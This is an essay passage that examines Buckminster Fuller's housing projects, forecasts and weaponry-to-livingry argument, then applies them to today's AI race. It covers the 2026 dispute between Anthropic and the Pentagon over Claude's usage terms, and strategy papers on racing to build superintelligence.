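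Fuller and the historians agree that mass production needed about $10 million for tooling. Fuller says Beech planned to make 20,000 houses a year, so recovering the full tooling cost in the first year would have added $500 to each house. Fuller and the historians disagree about why the project failed. Fuller says nobody put up the money because no industry existed to distribute, install and service the houses, and that he had warned the investors it would take another third of a century to develop one. Smithsonian magazine's *Home Sweet Duralumin* adds that the house was hard to fit to city building codes, that Fuller refused to modify the design, and that disagreements brought down his company. Marc Greuther, chief curator at The Henry Ford, told the magazine that returning servicemen wanted a home that was "cozy and traditional".

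Fuller's explanation leaves out his own part in the failure, and The New York Review of Books, reviewing Nevala-Lee's biography, notes that he lied about his failed businesses. But he had a point about distribution. He says Beech offered to make the house for $1,800, without the kitchen equipment and appliances. If so, most of the advertised $6,500 had to cover costs outside Beech's factory. Lustron, which made enamelled-steel houses in a former aircraft plant in Columbus, Ohio, got the money Fuller lacked, in federal loans of more than $30 million. It still failed in 1950 after making about 2,500 houses, partly because of trouble with dealers, transport and building codes.

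In the same years the builders of Levittown, a huge suburb on Long Island, succeeded with wooden houses of ordinary shape. They ran construction like an assembly line, except that specialised crews moved from house to house. Federal mortgage guarantees let veterans buy with little or no money down. Most families could not buy a house without a loan, so financing mattered more to them than having a house built like an aeroplane.

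### Designers and politicians

In 1961 Fuller proposed the World Design Science Decade, which asked architecture and design students around the world to spend 1965 to 1975 finding ways to use the planet's resources three times as efficiently. He called the wider change a "design science revolution", in which designers would invent better tools and show that they worked, and people would adopt them "without guns or weapons of any kind". Keyes reports that the programme did not get beyond its early stages.

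Fuller proposed the World Game as a peaceful answer to the war games of military planners. Players would use a gigantic computerised map of the world to test strategies for making all its inhabitants prosperous. Keyes, who took part as a student, describes the game as "at least a mental outlook", since the full map did not yet exist. One of Fuller's favourite strategies was a single electricity grid around the Earth, so that power stations on the night side could supply the day side. Engineers could design the grid, but governments would have to let the cables cross their borders and trust their rivals not to switch off the power.

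In *Critical Path*, Fuller writes that humanity's survival no longer depends on political, religious, economic or social organisations, but on the wisdom and integrity of individuals. He also insisted that nothing in politics could raise the performance per pound of the world's resources. But governments can make manufacturers design more efficient engines. In 1975 the US Congress passed a law setting fuel-economy standards, and ten years later the average new car went roughly twice as far on a gallon, though high petrol prices helped.

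Keyes thought that politics could hold back even a good design, as it had with the domes that never reached Calcutta. He writes that Fuller saw political inertia as universal but short-lived, so that the obstacles of the day hardly mattered over 25 years. Events have supported each of them in part. A year after Keyes wrote his essay, President Nixon reversed American policy towards China, so that obstacle did prove temporary, though it took a politician to remove it. But Keyes noted in 2009 that American hostility to Castro's Cuba had lasted fifty years, twice Fuller's 25-year period. Keyes also doubted that better performance would answer the moral demands raised by "draft cards, body counts, racism, or dictatorship".

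Fuller was willing to use political rivalry when it suited him. In 1959 he told *Newsweek* that if the Russians put up domes in China and elsewhere, the United States would have to spend millions to keep up. He looked forward to this "dome war", in which governments would have paid for housing out of the same fear that drove their spending on missiles.

### Fuller's forecasts

In *Operating Manual*, Fuller says that forecasts can reasonably reach about 25 years ahead, roughly the time industry takes to melt down old inventions and reuse the metal. He allowed thirty years for abundance to arrive by accident. That period ended around 1995, and about half of countries still fall short of a decent standard of living. No government has tried his ten-year route.

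In *Critical Path*, Fuller forecast a worldwide design science revolution in 1989, when children who had grown up with the Moon landings would be about twenty. It would turn humanity into a prosperous "one-world family". Instead, protesters and reformers led political revolutions that year that brought down the communist governments of eastern Europe, and the Cold War ended without designers first giving everyone a high standard of living. Treaties and political decisions then helped reduce the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. This is strong evidence against Fuller's belief that governments would keep arming until designers had ended scarcity.

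In *Operating Manual*, Fuller predicted in 1969 that by the twenty-first century either people would see that questions such as "What race? What nationality?" were absurd, or "men will no longer be living on Earth". Neither has happened. He was also forecasting more than thirty years ahead, beyond the limit he had set himself in the same chapter.

Fuller was also too pessimistic about humanity's odds of survival. In 1965 he thought it close to certain that before 2000 somebody would press one of the buttons that could destroy humanity. At the yearly risks implied by his 50-50 estimate, humanity had a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of reaching 2026. Its survival is some evidence that the risk was lower than he thought, but it can't show that the risk was low, because nobody would be alive to observe the other outcome. In September 1983, almost three months after Fuller died, a Soviet warning system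 reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

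## What the argument implies for later technology races

Keyes compared Fuller's theory with the ideas of the peace movement in 1970, but Fuller is absent from the main documents in today's argument about racing to build artificial intelligence: the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman. The AI race is still a good test of his premises, but where the documents' arguments resemble his, there is no sign that they came from him.

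### Spin-off and spin-on

Fuller described what is now called spin-off, in which the military pays for a technology and civilians get it later. Raytheon, for example, made magnetron tubes for radar in the Second World War and soon afterwards built the first microwave ovens around them. In spin-on, the military adopts civilian products. In 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer out of 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles, because they were much cheaper than specialised processors of similar power.

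AI began closer to Fuller's pattern. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for much of the early work at American universities. But the chips that made large neural networks practical in the 2010s were first developed for video games, and private investors have paid for most of the growth since. By Stanford University's count, American AI attracted about $109 billion of private investment in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which together came to less than 1 percent of the 2024 private investment.

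Civilians also got the technology before the military did. Anthropic released its AI model Claude to the public in March 2023, and the Pentagon began using it in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Fuller's premise about fear and money applies to later technology races only in a looser form. He wrote of leaders who feared for their "power structures", which included financial powers. A company that spends billions because it fears a competitor would fit that description, but its fear has nothing to do with weapons.

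### The dispute over Claude

A military that adopts a commercial product may have to accept the seller's conditions. Anthropic's terms allowed national security work but prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (formerly Defense), told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling by the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new wording, that the company refused, and that on 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as sabotage. No American company had received it before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation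 Takes Effect* (2026).

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about the weapons than about who should decide how Claude could be used. Anthropic held that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance, according to a federal court in California's summary in *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement. The department would not, however, let a supplier set the limits.

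The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic could change Claude. An official cited the company's ability to alter the model's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

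The courts have disagreed. In August a California judge found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld Hegseth's decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supplier could pose a risk even with "noble intentions". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version for ever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deceptive suppliers and did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk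 the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case, but Morse thought it probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

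Fuller never had this kind of leverage. Once the Marines had bought a dome, he could not change how it worked or refuse them the next version. But Anthropic's leverage was limited. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. A presidential memo in June had also required companies to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. A company that keeps its own product out of a weapon can't keep the capability out if its competitors sell something similar.

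### When one product serves both purposes

"Weaponry first" is wrong about today's AI models if it means that the military pays for a technology and gets it first. It is more accurate if it means that the military has priority in an emergency. The AI Action Plan recommends that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies and other owners of computing infrastructure to get priority access to their machines in a national emergency. Civilians may therefore get the technology first in peacetime but rank behind the military in a war.

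General-purpose AI also changes what it would mean to convert weaponry to livingry. A ton of aluminium in a bomber is not available for houses, but an army and a hospital can each use a copy of the same model, competing only for computing power. Conversion is also much easier than it was for Beech Aircraft, which could not mass-produce Fuller's house without expensive new tooling. An analyst can switch a model from summarising medical records to summarising intercepted messages by typing a different request.

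Unfortunately, switching from civilian back to military use is just as easy. Fuller could tell which of the two an aircraft factory served, at least until someone retooled it. A data centre can serve both at the same time, so moving money from military to civilian AI would do much less to limit weapons than he hoped. Rules about who may use a model, and for what, matter more, which is why a few words in Anthropic's contract caused so much trouble.

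### For and against racing

The AI Action Plan starts from the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It says the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily, and that America must win "just like we won the space race". The plan calls for lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and wider military use of AI. It also calls for research into how AI models work and how to control them, so its supporters can fairly say that a country can race without ignoring safety. In November 2026, Reuters reported President Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

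People who support an AI race with China could accept Fuller's premises that fear releases money and that the gains will spread to civilians. They cite his favourite example, the space race, to show what rivalry can achieve. But they would reject his claim that "you or me" is out of date. They argue that if China will build powerful AI anyway, American restraint would leave the danger in place and give China the advantage.

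But the comparison with space has a weakness. Losing the race to the Moon brought the Soviet Union little harm beyond embarrassment. A country that expected to lose a race for decisive military power would have far more reason to stop its rival from winning.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still favour some competition, including more chip factories at home and wider military use of AI, but oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The standoff depends on rivals being able to tell how close a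 project is to success, which is harder to observe than a missile silo.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a race to build it could provoke a war, and haste would make developers more likely to lose control of it. Even a government that won the race would hold so much power that it might endanger democracy at home. They conclude that the great powers face a problem of trust, in which each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the others would too.

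Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both sides racing at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above one half, so inspections can stop the race by building confidence that the rival will hold back. But if racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever the rival does. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a country would gain more from racing alone than from mutual restraint.

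Opponents of racing can agree that fear frees up money, which is part of what worries them. They can also accept Fuller's idea of precession, because it doesn't guarantee that a race's side effects will be as welcome as the bee's pollination. They would find it harder to accept his case for reaching abundance quickly, before the arms race ended in catastrophe. If hurrying makes each year more dangerous, finishing sooner may not be safer. A 2 percent annual risk over ten years gives an 18 percent chance of disaster, while a 5 percent annual risk over five years gives 23 percent.

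### A race to build livingry

Fuller's own idea for making rivalry useful was the "dome war" of 1959, in which fear would have motivated spending on housing. Keyes explains that Fuller thought the Russians might be planning a housing revolution based on his domes. Vice President Nixon suggested something similar that summer at an American exhibition in Moscow, when he asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether it would be better to compete over washing machines than rockets.

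The Soviet Union had already started a housing revolution, though with concrete panels instead of domes. In July 1957 its leaders promised to end the housing shortage within about twelve years, and tens of millions of people moved into new prefabricated flats. The United States did not respond with a crash programme. But after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October, Congress created NASA within a year. This comparison counts against Fuller's idea, because the new flats threatened nobody, while Sputnik showed that Soviet rockets could reach American cities.

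Rivals can also race to provide useful things when they are courting the same third country. Both superpowers built roads in Afghanistan during the Cold War, and the American dome at the Kabul trade fair was part of that contest. The AI Action Plan similarly calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries, and warns that those countries will otherwise turn to America's rivals. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models.

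The race to supply AI for peaceful purposes is probably the closest thing today to a dome war, and poorer countries could gain from it as Fuller hoped. But domes provided little more than shelter, while the chips and models that help a clinic can also help an army. The race may therefore add to the military rivalry it was meant to replace.

### Computers as referees

Fuller also hoped computers would settle arguments that politicians could not. In *Critical Path*, he says that only computer accounting will produce the figures to "persuade all humanity to divert high-science technology from weaponry to livingry". In the earlier *Operating Manual*, he argued that political and religious leaders could accept a computer's "utterly impersonal problem solutions" without losing face, because they would not be giving in to each other.

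His first example was Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers. In Fuller's account, Reuther was preparing to negotiate with General Motors in 1953, when members of his union were assembling some of the first mass-produced computers. He had them use the computers to calculate whether the company would make more money by granting or refusing a very generous package of pay and benefits, given that most of its workers were also its customers. The result was that granting it would make more. The directors laughed and said he must have used the wrong computers or misstated the problem. When their own computers produced the same result, they gave in, and within three years General Motors became the first company to earn a billion dollars after tax.

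General Motors' annual profits did pass a billion dollars in 1955, but they fell in each of the next three years, so Fuller is wrong that they then rose steadily for twenty years. The car market was booming in 1955, so that year's profit is not proof that the pay deal caused it.

Fuller's second example was electricity. He says private power companies refused to connect their networks to the government's rural grid until engineers on both sides used a computer to analyze the question. It calculated that the companies would earn 30 percent more by joining, and President Lyndon Johnson then removed the political obstacles. Fuller predicted that by the end of the 1980s similar calculations would lead to a single world grid, with a link across the Bering Strait. He says the Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau took the plan to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, whose experts found it "feasible"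 and "desirable".

Nobody has built the link, and even the mainland United States still has three main grids with only weak connections between them. In 2018 researchers at a US government laboratory presented computer simulations in which stronger links between the eastern and western grids produced benefits of up to $2.50 for every dollar spent. But Peter Fairley reported in *How a Plan to Save the Power System Disappeared* (2020) that officials in the Department of Energy held back the study, whose results were bad for coal. By withholding it, they could keep it from persuading anyone without finding a mistake in the calculation.

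The main objection to Fuller's idea is that interested parties choose the question and supply the data. The General Motors directors had already raised it when they said Reuther must have misstated the problem. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study of the world's future, forecast that growth would end in collapse if existing trends continued, which was much closer to Malthus than to Fuller. Critics at the University of Sussex disagreed about what to put into the model. When they added steady technical progress, they found that they could put off the collapse.

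Fuller saw part of this problem. In *Critical Path* he says that asking a computer "What shall I do?" is useless, and that people must give it two possible results to compare on a single scale of value. He also warns that its answers will be wrong unless people program it truthfully. But often the whole dispute is about which scale to use. In both of his examples the scale was profit, and the people who needed persuading already wanted more of it. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to be stronger than the other, and no calculation could satisfy both. Each also had good reason to hide the military data needed for a correct answer.

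Today's AI models would be harder to accept as referees than the calculating machines Fuller had in mind, because companies train them to behave in particular ways. The Pentagon was unwilling to rely on a model that an American company could alter, and the Chinese government would have even more reason to distrust such a model's advice.

A computer model once helped governments in roughly the way Fuller described. In the late 1970s, delegates to a United Nations conference on the law of the sea could not agree on how much mining companies should pay for minerals from the deep seabed. A team at MIT had built a model of a deep-seabed mine's costs and profits. James Sebenius, a member of the American delegation, describes in *The Computer as Mediator* (1981) how delegates from rich and poor countries came to trust it. Its results gave them a respectable reason to drop positions they had defended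 in public, and they agreed on terms. In 1982, President Reagan refused to sign the treaty because he objected to its rules on seabed mining.
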